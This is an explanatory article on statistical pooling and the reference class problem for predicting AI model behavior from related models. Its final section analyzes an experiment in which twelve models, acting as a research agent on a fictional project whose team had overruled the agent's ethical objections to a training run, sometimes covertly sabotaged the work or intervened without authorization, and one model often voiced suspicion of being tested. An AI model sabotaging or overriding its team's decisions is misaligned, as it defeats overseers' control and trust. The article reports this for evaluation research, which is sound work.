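# Choosing the grouping structure for pooling evidence about AI models

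## Pooling evidence about AI models: the basic statistics

An evaluation of an AI model usually estimates a rate, such as how often the model solves a certain kind of task, refuses a certain kind of request or breaks a certain rule. The evaluator runs the model repeatedly and counts the results. A newly released model may have had only a handful of runs, or none on the behavior in question, while similar older models have had thousands. Pooling uses the older models' results to improve the estimate for the new one. One reason to pool is that runs can be expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), puts the cost of a single task on some benchmarks at hundreds of dollars.

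A model's "relatives" can be models from the same developer (the organization that trained and released them) or the same family (the models that one developer releases under one name and generation). They can also be models of similar size, models trained with the same method, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, or models released in the same few months. A new model has different relatives under each definition, so the prediction for it depends on which definition is used. Pooling formulas need a grouping as input, but whether one grouping is more correct than another is a philosophical problem that no formula can settle.

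### From no pooling to partial pooling

No pooling estimates each model's rate from that model's own runs. Complete pooling ignores differences within a group and gives every member the group's average. The usual teaching example of how both can go wrong is household radon in Minnesota. In the lecture notes *Introduction to Multilevel Models*, Lac Qui Parle County has the highest average radon level of the state's 85 counties, based on measurements from two homes. It would be rash to conclude either that this county is the worst in the state or that all 85 counties have the same level.

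Partial pooling lies between the two. Gelman and Hill, in *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models*, a standard text, introduce the subject with students in schools: one regression describes the students within each school and a second describes how the schools differ. Their chapter on *Multilevel Linear Models* presents the method as a compromise between no pooling and complete pooling. In AI evaluation, runs take the place of students and models take the place of schools. When the data are roughly normal, the compromise is a weighted average:

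estimate = group mean + w × (own rate − group mean), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the sampling variance, which measures how much the observed rate would vary if the evaluator repeated the same test on the same model. The group-level variance, τ², measures how much the true rates differ among the members of the group. If the true rates are all equal, τ² and w are zero and the formula gives complete pooling. As τ² grows without limit, w approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the model's own observed rate.

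Suppose a new model shows some behavior in 2 of 20 runs, a rate of 10%, and its group averages 40%. The sampling variance is 0.012. If true rates in the group have a standard deviation τ of 0.20, the weight on the model's own rate is w = 0.04 / 0.052 = 0.77, and the estimate is about 17%. If τ is 0.05, then w = 0.0025 / 0.0145 = 0.17, and the estimate is about 35%. With the same runs and group average, assuming that the group's models are more alike roughly doubles the estimate.

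| Runs of the new model (10% observed) | Estimate if τ = 0.20 | Estimate if τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40% ± 20 | 40% ± 5 |
| 20 | 17% ± 10 | 35% ± 5 |
| 200 | 11% ± 3 | 20% ± 3 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations in percentage points, calculated as if the group mean and τ were known exactly. Even after 200 runs, the estimates under the two assumptions differ by nine points.

The value 0.012 is 0.4 × 0.6 / 20, the variance of a rate over 20 runs when the true rate equals the group mean. Using the model's own 10% would give 0.0045 and, with τ = 0.05, an estimate of 29% instead of 35%. When a behavior occurs in none of 20 runs, which is common in safety testing, using the model's own rate gives a sampling variance of zero, so no pooling happens, as if 20 runs had proved that the behavior never occurs. In practice, analysts therefore usually treat the counts as binomial and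 pool on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), which has no floor at 0 or ceiling at 1.

### Estimating the group-level variance

*Analysis of Variance* (Gelman, 2005) gives the simplest way to estimate τ². The observed rates of a group's members vary because of both real differences and sampling noise, so the analyst subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the observed rates. For example, suppose five relatives with 20 runs each show rates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The variance of these rates is 0.025. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 0.012 leaves τ² = 0.013, a τ of about 0.11. With this value, the new model's estimate is 24%.

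However, five members are very few for estimating τ². For normal data, a variance computed from five values has a standard error of about 70% of its value, so in the example τ² is 0.013 give or take 0.018. That range includes zero, as well as a value that would put the estimate below 20%. More runs per relative would reduce the noise that the analyst subtracts, but the group would still have only five members.

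Bayesian analyses handle the difficulty by putting a prior distribution on τ, which can strongly influence the results in small groups. One example in Luettgau and colleagues compares two models, and its prior for the spread between models is a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.4 percentage points near a rate of 40%. The models in the example answered thousands of questions, enough to outweigh this kind of prior. For a model with 20 runs, a spread of that size would give its own data less than 5% of the weight in its estimate.

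### A model with no runs of its own

An untested model is the limiting case. With no runs, the sampling variance is infinite and w is zero, so the estimate is the group mean.

The choice of group also has its largest effect here. Suppose a model's developer has other models that average 20%, while the model's size class averages 60%, with the same τ in both groups. The two groupings give predictions that differ by (1 − w) × 40 points. With τ = 0.20, the difference is 40 points for an untested model, about 9 after 20 runs, and about 1 after 200. The grouping therefore matters little to an evaluator who can do a few hundred runs, at least when τ is this large.

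More testing of the relatives does not help much either. Gelman's paper describes an industrial experiment that applies four treatments to 20 machines, five machines to a treatment, and measures each machine six times. Each treatment has 30 measurements, but counting them as independent gives the wrong standard error, because the uncertainty about a treatment depends on the differences among its five machines. The same reasoning applies with models in place of machines and developers in place of treatments. If a developer has five tested models with 20 runs each and τ is 0.20, the prediction for its sixth model has a standard error of 22.4 points. Unlimited runs on those five would lower it to 21.9, and testing fifty relatives would lower it to 20.3. No amount of data on relatives would lower it below τ, which is 20 points.

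A tighter group can help. With three closely related models (τ = 0.05), again with 20 runs each, an analyst can predict an untested model to within about 8.6 points, far better than with fifty loosely related ones. But three models are too few to establish that τ is 0.05, so the analyst has to base that value on something else, such as knowledge of how the models were trained.

### Nested and crossed groups

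Groups are nested when each lower unit belongs to exactly one higher unit, as students belong to schools. Model families are nested within developers. Groups are crossed when a model belongs to one group of each kind and neither kind is nested within the other. A primer from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, gives the example of country and year, since each observation has both. Training method and developer are crossed because several developers use reinforcement learning and most use more than one method.

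Take a model i with developer d, training method t and a measured size. An analyst who nests training methods within developers writes

log-odds(i) = μ + β × size(i) + a(d) + b(d, t) + e(i)

and an analyst who crosses them writes

log-odds(i) = μ + β × size(i) + a(d) + c(t) + e(i)

In both equations, μ is the overall average, β is the effect of size (usually the logarithm of the number of parameters), a(d) is the developer's deviation from the average, and e(i) is the individual model's own deviation. Each lettered term has a mean of zero and its own group-level variance, so the analysis pools developers by one amount and training methods by another. The nested equation uses b(d, t), a separate effect of reinforcement learning for each developer, so the effect at one developer gives no specific information about the effect at another. The crossed equation instead uses c(t), a single effect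 of reinforcement learning that all developers share.

The nested and crossed equations give different predictions for a developer's first reasoning model. Suppose that, on the plain percentage scale, all models average 40%, this developer's earlier models average 10 points below that, and reasoning models from other developers average 15 points above it. With no data on reasoning models from this developer, the nested equation sets b(d, t) to zero and predicts 30%. The crossed equation adds both effects and predicts 45%. Grouping by training method alone would give a prediction of 55%.

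Crossing thus uses more of the evidence, but it assumes that a training method shifts the rate by the same amount wherever developers apply it. An analyst who doubts this can keep c(t) and add b(d, t) back as an interaction. For an untested combination, the interaction leaves the prediction unchanged but widens its uncertainty.

Crossing also needs overlap in the data. If every reasoning model in the data set comes from one developer, and that developer has released nothing else, then developer and method are confounded, meaning that no analysis of those data can separate their effects. A fitted equation will still give an estimate for each, but the prior determines how the effect is divided between them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for agent leaderboards, priors can yield estimates for weakly supported comparisons but cannot connect parts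 of the data that have no models or test conditions in common. An experiment can create the overlap deliberately by training each of several base models (pretrained networks, before any later training) with each of several methods.

### Covariates, fixed effects and random effects

Both equations included size as a covariate, a measured property used to predict behavior, and developer as a label, which has no order. If an analyst instead sorts models by size into small, medium and large, the statistical model pulls each one toward the average of its bin and ignores the fact that medium lies between the other two. A covariate uses the order of the sizes and the distances between them, and it can give a prediction for a size that no tested model has. However, the analyst must assume a shape for the relationship, usually a straight line, and a prediction beyond the largest tested model is only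 as reliable as that assumption. Release date can be either a covariate or a label. Developer can only be a label unless someone measures the properties of developers that make their models differ.

When the equation includes a covariate, pooling pulls a model's estimate toward the regression line's value for models like it, and τ² becomes the variance that remains around the line. A good covariate makes τ² smaller and the pooling stronger. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026), a study of seven multilingual models, shows how large the reduction can be, though its groups are languages. On tests of language understanding, the standard deviation of scores between languages was 7.8 percentage points. Properties of the languages, such as script, resource class and distance from English, explained 79% of the variance, leaving a standard deviation of roughly 3.6 points. When the data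 points are whole models and the equation allows for differences that the covariates leave unexplained, the method is called meta-regression.

The terms "fixed effect" and "random effect" have several competing definitions. Gelman bases the distinction on the analyst's question, with fixed effects for inferences about groups already in the data and random effects for inferences about new ones. In pooling, a conventional fixed effect is a group term with infinite variance, so its estimate is not pulled toward the average. Leaving the term out is equivalent to setting its variance to zero. A random effect has a variance in between, which the data help to estimate. The choice makes little difference for a developer with dozens of tested models. For a developer with only one, a fixed effect uses that model's result as the developer's estimate, without adjustment. For a company that has just released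 its first model, fixed effects give no prediction, while random effects predict the overall average, with the spread among developers as the uncertainty.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, applies the same distinction to test questions. It separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the questions that could have been in it. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. To estimate generalized accuracy, the NIST team gives each question a random effect for its difficulty.

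### What current evaluation methods group

Statisticians have used these tools for decades, and their use in AI evaluation has been spreading since 2025. But nearly all of the grouping there is below the level of the individual model.

HiBayES groups repeated runs within items, items within subdomains such as a particular coding benchmark, and subdomains within domains such as coding or reasoning. This keeps a domain with more questions from dominating the estimate of overall performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the answers is 78%, because there were more reasoning questions, while the hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two domains. The top level of the equation is a single distribution from which every model is drawn, so it treats all models as equally related. In the agent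 example, these models are o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI made the first three.

Luettgau and colleagues mention developer and family as possible further sources of variation and suggest that experience with a model's family can inform the prior. One future extension they list is predicting an untested model's capabilities from those of another model from the same developer or family. The accompanying software, hibayes, could already do part of this. Its documentation, *Statistical Models*, describes ready-made statistical models with two or three nested levels, and a user could put developers at the top. The ready-made regression for crossed groups treats them as fixed effects, without pooling, so a user who wants developers and training methods crossed and partially pooled has to write the equation as custom code.

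*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML workshop, 2026) used the same package to compare hierarchical statistical models with three simpler ways of computing uncertainty. Methods that ignored the structure of the evaluation data gave biased estimates, which can make two models look different when they are not. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap, a method that resamples whole groups of observations. This is good evidence for accounting for hierarchy when data are scarce, but it is not evidence about whether a developer's models resemble one another.

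NIST AI 800-3 draws on 22 models and three benchmarks. The agency's announcement, NIST's *New Report*, divides variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question, both below the level of the model. Other recent work uses still lower levels. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) pools across the tasks of one fixed system, with as few as five trials per task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) resamples scenarios, configurations and runs within each software application.

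Even analyses that mainly study models tend to treat them as unrelated. DEPART lists its seven models by family, two each from Qwen, Cohere and Sarvam and one from GPT-OSS, but its equation has no term for family, so the seven model effects absorb any similarity within a family. The agent-leaderboard analysis by Hardy and colleagues counts GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models, each drawn independently from the population of frontier models. This may do little harm when ranking the models on a leaderboard, but it means that predictions for a new release ignore the most obvious clue, which is how the release is related to existing models.

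An exception is *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, and an analysis that treats them as independent draws overstates its precision. The paper therefore used random effects for architecture, the contributor who submitted the model and the kind of later training, all crossed with each other and with the benchmark. Differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, contributor for 8.6%, architecture for 4.2% and later training for 1.9%.

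On these figures, a model's contributor accounts for about twice as much of the variation in scores as its architecture. But contributor is a poor proxy for developer, because contributors on this leaderboard are often third parties adapting someone else's model, and the label also captures differences in documentation and in whether a model stayed available. The gap also depends on the other terms in the equation. When model size was added as a covariate and its slope was allowed to vary between groups, contributor's share was 7.8% and architecture's was 6.3%.

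## The reference class problem for AI models

Predictions depend on the choice of group, and this was known long before AI evaluation. Philosophers call it the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of cases in which an outcome's observed frequency serves as its probability for a new case. John Venn, a Victorian logician, observed that every single thing has an indefinite number of properties and therefore belongs to an indefinite number of classes. He considered the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to two groups, Englishmen of fifty and people with tuberculosis, whose members reach that age at different rates. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, named the problem in *The Theory of Probability* (1949).

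A newly released AI model presents the same problem as Smith, because its developer, size and training method each put it in a different class. The frequencies for these classes can differ and all be correct, but the evaluator needs a single prediction.

### Reichenbach's rule and where it fails

Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Members of a narrower class resemble the new case in more respects, but there are fewer of them, so the class's frequency is less certain. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, adds that narrowing a class by an irrelevant attribute gains nothing. For example, splitting reasoning models by the first letter of their names would only make the samples smaller.

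Narrowing a reference class far enough leaves only one member. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and sues. Her background risk depends on whether the court compares her with the general population, women under fifty or smokers. A class based on everything known about her would contain only her. The frequency in such a class can only be zero or one, and nobody knows which before the outcome.

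AI models differ from plaintiffs because an evaluator can run the same model thousands of times. The model's own runs then form a reference class, and if there are enough of them, Reichenbach's rule tells the evaluator to use that class and ignore related models. With only 20 runs, the evaluator has to decide whether the statistics count as reliable. The prediction then depends entirely on those runs if they do, and ignores them otherwise. An untested model has no runs of its own, so the evaluator must use a wider class.

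Even runs of a single named model may come from different systems. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes this versioning problem in closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. A developer can change the system behind a name without announcing it, and that system may include hidden instructions and filters as well as the model. On a test of recognizing prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. An evaluator who uses last month's runs to predict next month's behavior may therefore be treating different systems as one. Using a downloaded copy of an open model avoids this problem.

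The rule has a different weakness when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. In an old example that Franklin repeats, Jones is a Texan and a philosopher, 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and there are no figures on Texan philosophers. Franklin calls the problem of combining the two percentages unsolved. Reichenbach thought that nothing follows in such a case until someone gathers data on the overlap. That advice can be useless for AI models. In the earlier example, the developer's models average 20% and the size class averages 60%. If the new model is the developer's first of that size, it is the only member of the overlap, so gathering the data means testing the new model, which the evaluator wanted to avoid.

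Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, disagrees with Reichenbach and offers a formula for combining two frequencies. Picture every pair consisting of one member of the first class and one member of the second, and keep only the pairs whose members agree, meaning that both show the behavior or neither does. The prediction is the share of these pairs in which both show it:

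prediction = r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

In Thorn's example, Robert lives on a side of a building where 60% of residents own cars and on a floor where 40% do. The formula gives him a 50% chance of owning a car. For the new AI model, whose two reference classes have rates of 20% and 60%, it gives 27%.

This formula uses only the two class frequencies, which is a serious limitation for AI models. If the developer's models and the size class both average 20%, it gives 6%, even if all models also average 20% and so neither class is unusual. The crossed equation of the previous section avoids this by measuring each class's deviation from the overall average. Without partial pooling, it amounts to adding the log-odds of the two classes and subtracting the log-odds of the overall average.

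| Developer's models | Size class | All models | Pairs formula | Log-odds formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 27% | 36% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 27% | 60% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 6% | 20% |

In the second row, the developer is average and only the size class is unusual, so the log-odds formula gives the size class's rate. The two formulas agree when the overall average is 50%. Both assume that combining this developer with this model size has no extra effect, which data on the separate classes cannot confirm.

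### Hájek's argument that Bayesians have the problem too

Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, not just frequentism. Frequentists identify probability with frequency, so they must say which frequency they mean. The classical interpretation divides the possibilities into equally likely ones, so the probability depends on how they are divided. The logical interpretation treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, which varies with the evidence chosen. The propensity interpretation treats probability as the tendency of a physical setup to produce an outcome, so its defenders must say which features belong to the setup.

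Subjectivists, including most Bayesians, treat probability as degree of belief. Some require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, which avoids the reference class problem because it doesn't tie beliefs to any class. But an evaluator could then give an untested model a 5% or a 95% chance of misbehaving and be equally rational. Hájek calls accounts of this sort "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why anyone should act on the resulting probabilities. A subjectivist who also requires beliefs to match known frequencies has to choose which class to take those frequencies from.

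Hájek separates the metaphysical question of what the probability of a single case is from the epistemological question of which probability a person should use. He thinks the metaphysical question disappears once we treat all probability as conditional. On this view, the new model's chance of misbehaving is 20% given its developer and 60% given its size, and there is no further unconditional probability to discover. But he concedes that he has no solution to the epistemological question, which is the one an evaluator faces when deciding whether to approve a release.

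In Bayesian partial pooling, choosing a reference class means judging which models are exchangeable. Models are exchangeable to an analyst if swapping their names before any results are in would not change what the analyst expects. An analyst who draws a new model's rate from its developer's distribution is treating that model as exchangeable with the developer's other models. Another analyst might reject that assumption because the developer has just changed its training method. Before the new model's first run, their estimates of its rate can differ by 40 points even though both analysts are consistent.

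### What a hierarchical statistical model settles

A hierarchical statistical model improves on Reichenbach's rule because it has no cutoff for reliable statistics and lets the analyst use several classes at once, each with its own group-level variance.

Suppose four tested models from one developer average 20 points below the overall mean, and models from the same developer typically differ from one another by 15 points. The developer's record lowers the prediction for its next model by about 6 points if developers typically differ by only 5 points, and by about 18 if they differ by 20. Training method or size can contribute to the prediction in the same way, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one of them as the right reference class.

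The analyst must still decide which classes go into the equation. Five labels (developer, family, size, training method and release period) can form 31 combinations, before counting interactions. Each label also has debatable boundaries. A company that fine-tunes another company's open model could count as the developer of the resulting model or only as its distributor. Some classes that could matter, such as models distilled from the same stronger model, may be missing from the data if developers haven't disclosed the distillation.

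One response is to include every recorded label in the equation and rely on the estimated variances to shrink the effects of useless labels toward zero. This is reasonable with thousands of entries, as in the leaderboard analysis by Hardy and colleagues. With only a few dozen models, many of the variance estimates would mostly reflect the prior, so the analyst needs some way to choose which labels to include.

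### Choosing classes by statistical model selection

Cheng proposes that choosing a reference class is the same problem as fitting a curve to scattered points. An overly narrow class is like a very wiggly curve that passes close to every point but follows the noise, so it predicts new cases badly. An overly broad class misses real differences, like a straight line through points that clearly bend. Statisticians have criteria for balancing fit against complexity, and Cheng argues that courts can use them to compare reference classes.

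The best-known criterion for comparing statistical models is the Akaike information criterion, AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of quantities the analyst estimates from the data and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the fitted equation accounts for the data. Lower values are better. A grouping by developer and a grouping by size are two statistical models of the same results, so an analyst can compute AIC for both.

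In a made-up example, 24 AI models come from six developers and fall into three size classes. Predicting with developer averages gives a root-mean-square error of 13.4 percentage points, and predicting with size-class averages gives 15.5. The developer grouping fits better, but it requires six averages instead of three. It scores better on AIC by about 1 point, a negligible margin. On a common version of AIC that corrects for small samples, the size classes score better by about 4 points. So with 24 models, the choice of grouping can depend on which of two respectable criteria is used.

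Cheng limits the claim to the courtroom. Nobody knows how to find the single best statistical model, but a court only has to decide which of two parties has proposed the better class. Some disputes about AI have this form. A developer might compare its new reasoning model with its own well-behaved earlier releases, while a critic compares it with other companies' reasoning models. Both comparisons are plausible, and each favors the side that offers it, as Cheng expects of litigants. An evaluator working alone has no opponent to limit the candidates. If the evaluator tries all 31 combinations on 24 models, the best-scoring combination will probably owe some of its score to luck. Testing the groupings on models held out of the fit is a more direct check, but it requires enough models to set some aside.

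In reply to Cheng, Franklin proposes finding the features relevant to the outcome, meaning those that correlate with it and don't just repeat information from other features. The ideal reference class is the set of cases that share all these features with the new case. Franklin's example is Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian drug smuggler whose sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier trips. The estimate was based on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same New York airport. Shonubi also worked as a bridge toll collector, but nobody had reason to think that toll collectors were a relevant class.

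That example relies heavily on prior knowledge, and an analysis of AI models would have to as well. Among 24 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance, so an analyst could easily overlook a feature that matters. The ideal class for a new release would contain models with the same developer, size, training method and period, but usually none of those models will have been tested. The evaluator then faces the same problem as in the case of Jones the Texan philosopher.

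### Learning from disagreement between predictors

Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert argued in 2025 that the problem becomes more tractable when someone makes many predictions. They consider two predictors, meaning rules that assign a probability to every case, which fit the data equally well on every class anyone has checked but often give different answers. Their procedure, which builds on earlier work by Roth and others, uses the disagreement itself to define a new reference class:

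1. Collect the cases where the two predictions differ by more than some margin, such as 5 percentage points.
2. Separate the cases where the first predictor gives the higher number from those where the second does, and take the larger group.
3. Compare both predictors' averages in that group with the observed frequency. The averages are more than 5 points apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than 2.5 points.
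4. Shift that predictor's values in the group to remove its average error, then start again.

Each correction lowers the predictor's squared error. Since squared error can't fall below zero, the process must stop, and it stops when the two predictors agree closely on nearly all cases. If a hospital has two conflicting predictors of which patients will return, it can improve them until they rarely conflict, without first deciding which patient groups matter. Roth and Tolbert don't claim to solve the problem for any one patient, since the final predictors could agree about that patient and still be wrong.

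The procedure needs a lot of data. In the paper's example, making two fairly good predictors agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, takes up to about 34,000 cases. By the same formula, which leaves out constant factors, 40 cases would guarantee agreement only to within about 34 points on about two-thirds of cases. The general guarantee is therefore nearly useless for a few dozen AI models.

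The basic idea can still help when the disagreement is large. Suppose one predictor groups models by developer and predicts a rate of 20% for a certain set of models, while another groups them by size and predicts 60%. At least one of them is off by 20 points or more. If the true rates within the set have a standard deviation of 20 points, testing four models well reduces the standard error of their average to 10 points, which is about what an evaluator needs to detect such an error. If the predictions were 35% and 45%, the evaluator would need 64 models, all from the set on which the predictors disagree. An evaluator with a few dozen models can therefore reject a badly wrong grouping but can't choose between two that are roughly right.

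Counting runs instead of models doesn't solve this problem, just as extra measurements of the same machines didn't help in Gelman's industrial experiment. Forty models answering a thousand questions each give 40,000 cases, but those cases can only reconcile predictions about further questions put to the same forty models. The guarantee also assumes that the cases in the data and future cases are random draws from the same source, and it's unclear whether AI models are random draws from any source.

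### Whether models are a sample from a population

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) raises the reference class problem for research on the internal workings of language models. When researchers find a mechanism in GPT-2, they usually hope that it exists in other models too, but they haven't agreed on what the population of models is or what would count as a representative sample. Trott adds that even the full set of existing models wouldn't be representative of the possible ones, because research and commercial interests determine which models get built.

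Trott proposes asking in which respects a finding carries over from one model to another. Two models might contain components that do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit in the same place in the network, connect to other components in the same way or correspond to similar regions of parameter space. Trott tried this out on Pythia, a set of small open models, using four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Trott tracked a simple component, an attention head that attends to the previous token (a word or piece of a word).

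In all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, and in larger models they appeared somewhat earlier and became stronger. The growth curves of two models of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for two of different sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The location of the heads was much less consistent. In the smallest models, they tended to form in either the third or the fourth layer, depending on the seed.

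Models of the same size varied little in the timing of this component but more in its position. How much the models in a group vary therefore depends on the behavior as well as the group. An evaluator who finds that a developer's models refuse requests at similar rates has learned little about whether they cheat on tests at similar rates.

Trott anticipates the objection that seeds of one architecture are a very narrow reference class, and replies that if generalization failed even there, it would be unlikely to succeed elsewhere. Seeds are also random, so the nine versions are a random sample of all the models that the same training procedure could have produced. The models that companies choose to release are not a random sample from any definite population.

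*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines evaluations in which AI models often grade other models' answers. It treats models as fixed rather than as a sample from a population, because researchers usually select them "with intent" and don't generally seek to generalize to a population of models. It treats test questions and prompt wordings as random, because researchers want conclusions about all the questions and wordings they might have used.

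Much can depend on the models selected. In the same paper's analysis of safety ratings, differences among three judges accounted for 44% of the variance, and disagreement between judges on particular items added another 17%. Messing also computes confidence intervals that allow for new judges. When the conclusion concerns only the judges used, these intervals are too wide, covering the true value 99 to 100% of the time instead of 95%.

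When models are selected on purpose, there is good reason to doubt that they are representative, but an evaluator may still want to draw conclusions about other models. Gelman's distinction between fixed and random effects implies that someone choosing which of four models to buy loses nothing by treating them as fixed, but an evaluator who wants to predict how a fifth will perform has to assume some distribution that includes it. That distribution describes a hypothetical population, something like the models that current developers might release next, and the evaluator has to argue that past releases are a fair guide to it.

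A few models provide little evidence about what such a distribution looks like. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether six models could tell words they had produced from words a user had supplied. The main analysis treats the six models as fixed effects. As a check, they repeated it with models as random effects, and all the main conclusions held. They still describe their estimates of differences between models as specific to these six.

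That check is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the random effects allowed models to differ only in their average level. One main finding of the experiment with a delayed test concerned the effect of telling the model after each answer whether it was right. The models reacted to this feedback in very different ways. In the shorter version of the test, it slightly improved Llama 3.3 70B's ability to tell the two sources apart, while Gemma 3 12B began to reverse its answers systematically. Predicting how a seventh model would respond to feedback requires an estimate of how much that effect varies between models, which a random effect on the average level doesn't provide.

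Six models are too few to estimate such a variance well, and these six are far from independent. Four are versions of Gemma 3, in two sizes and with or without an extra training step that prepares a model for compression, and the other two belong to the Llama family. If the relevant unit is the family, the sample size is two. For normally distributed values, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would then run from about 0.4 to 32 times the estimate, compared with 0.6 to 2.5 times for six independent models.

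## One experiment on twelve models under several groupings

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six developers in the same simulated situation. Each model plays a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company, where the team has decided to go ahead with a training run over the agent's ethical objections. The agent can do the work, refuse, or interfere without authorization. Interference counts as covert sabotage if the agent hides it from the team and as disclosed intervention if the agent tells them. Each model had 20 runs in Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI model simulates the agent's surroundings. GPT-5.5, itself one of the twelve models, classified the transcripts.

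| Model | Developer | Covert sabotage (of 20) | Any unauthorized intervention (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 11 | 19 |
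| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | 0 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 1 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 0 | 3 |

### Covert sabotage and the next Gemini Pro

Suppose an evaluator wants to predict how often the next Gemini Pro would commit covert sabotage in this scenario. Its predecessor did so in 11 of 20 runs, which gives a prediction of 55%. Pooling Google's two models gives 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), and pooling all twelve models gives 5% (12 of 240).

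The 5% looks the most precise. Treating the 240 runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8.5%, compared with 34% to 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. But the narrow interval is for the average of the twelve models, and only Kimi K2.6 has an observed rate of 5%, which comes from one run in 20. The usual pooling equations assume that true rates cluster around the group mean, which doesn't fit one model at 55% and eleven at or near zero.

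Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly differs from the other models in the counts, but we can't tell from them which of its properties a future model would need to share to behave the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a Google model, a Pro model and a member of the 3.1 generation. It is also one of the two models that the researchers mainly used to develop the scenario, and it voiced suspicion of being tested in 12 of its 20 runs, compared with 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and at most 2 for any model from another developer. Each of these properties suggests a grouping, but the groupings are confounded because all the properties occur together in one model.

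Gemini 3.5 Flash committed no covert sabotage, which is some evidence against a trait common to all Google models. But it belongs to another product line and a later generation, so its result is weak evidence about the next Pro. Suspicion of being tested doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage on its own either. The model committed covert sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't, a difference far too small to interpret.

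Each of the three predictions corresponds to a different probability that the next Gemini Pro will resemble its predecessor. Suppose its rate will be either 55%, like its predecessor's, or near zero, like most other models'. Its expected rate is then about 55% times the probability that it resembles its predecessor. A prediction of 55% corresponds to certainty, 27.5% to an even chance, and 5% to about one chance in eleven. Estimating that probability would require models with high rates whose successors had also been tested, and the experiment has none. The rate stayed at zero across the four Opus models, but we'd also expect that if covert sabotage were simply rare.

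It isn't clear which model counts as the next Gemini Pro. According to The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*, Gemini 3.5 Pro had not appeared when the Flash models came out. Google later released Gemini 4 Argon. Its name doesn't include "Pro", but a customer testimonial published by Google DeepMind compares it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who groups models by lineage has to decide whether Argon continues the Pro line.

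### Any intervention and the next Claude Opus

Counting disclosed interventions as well gives much more variation to work with, since every model intervened at least twice. The possible predictions for the next Claude Opus are then:

| Grouping | Interventions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 100 of 240 | 42% |
| Anthropic's five models | 39 of 100 | 39% |
| The four Opus models | 28 of 80 | 35% |
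| Opus 4.8 only | 5 of 20 | 25% |

These predictions are much closer together than those for Gemini. The 95% interval for Opus 4.8 alone, 11% to 47%, includes all four.

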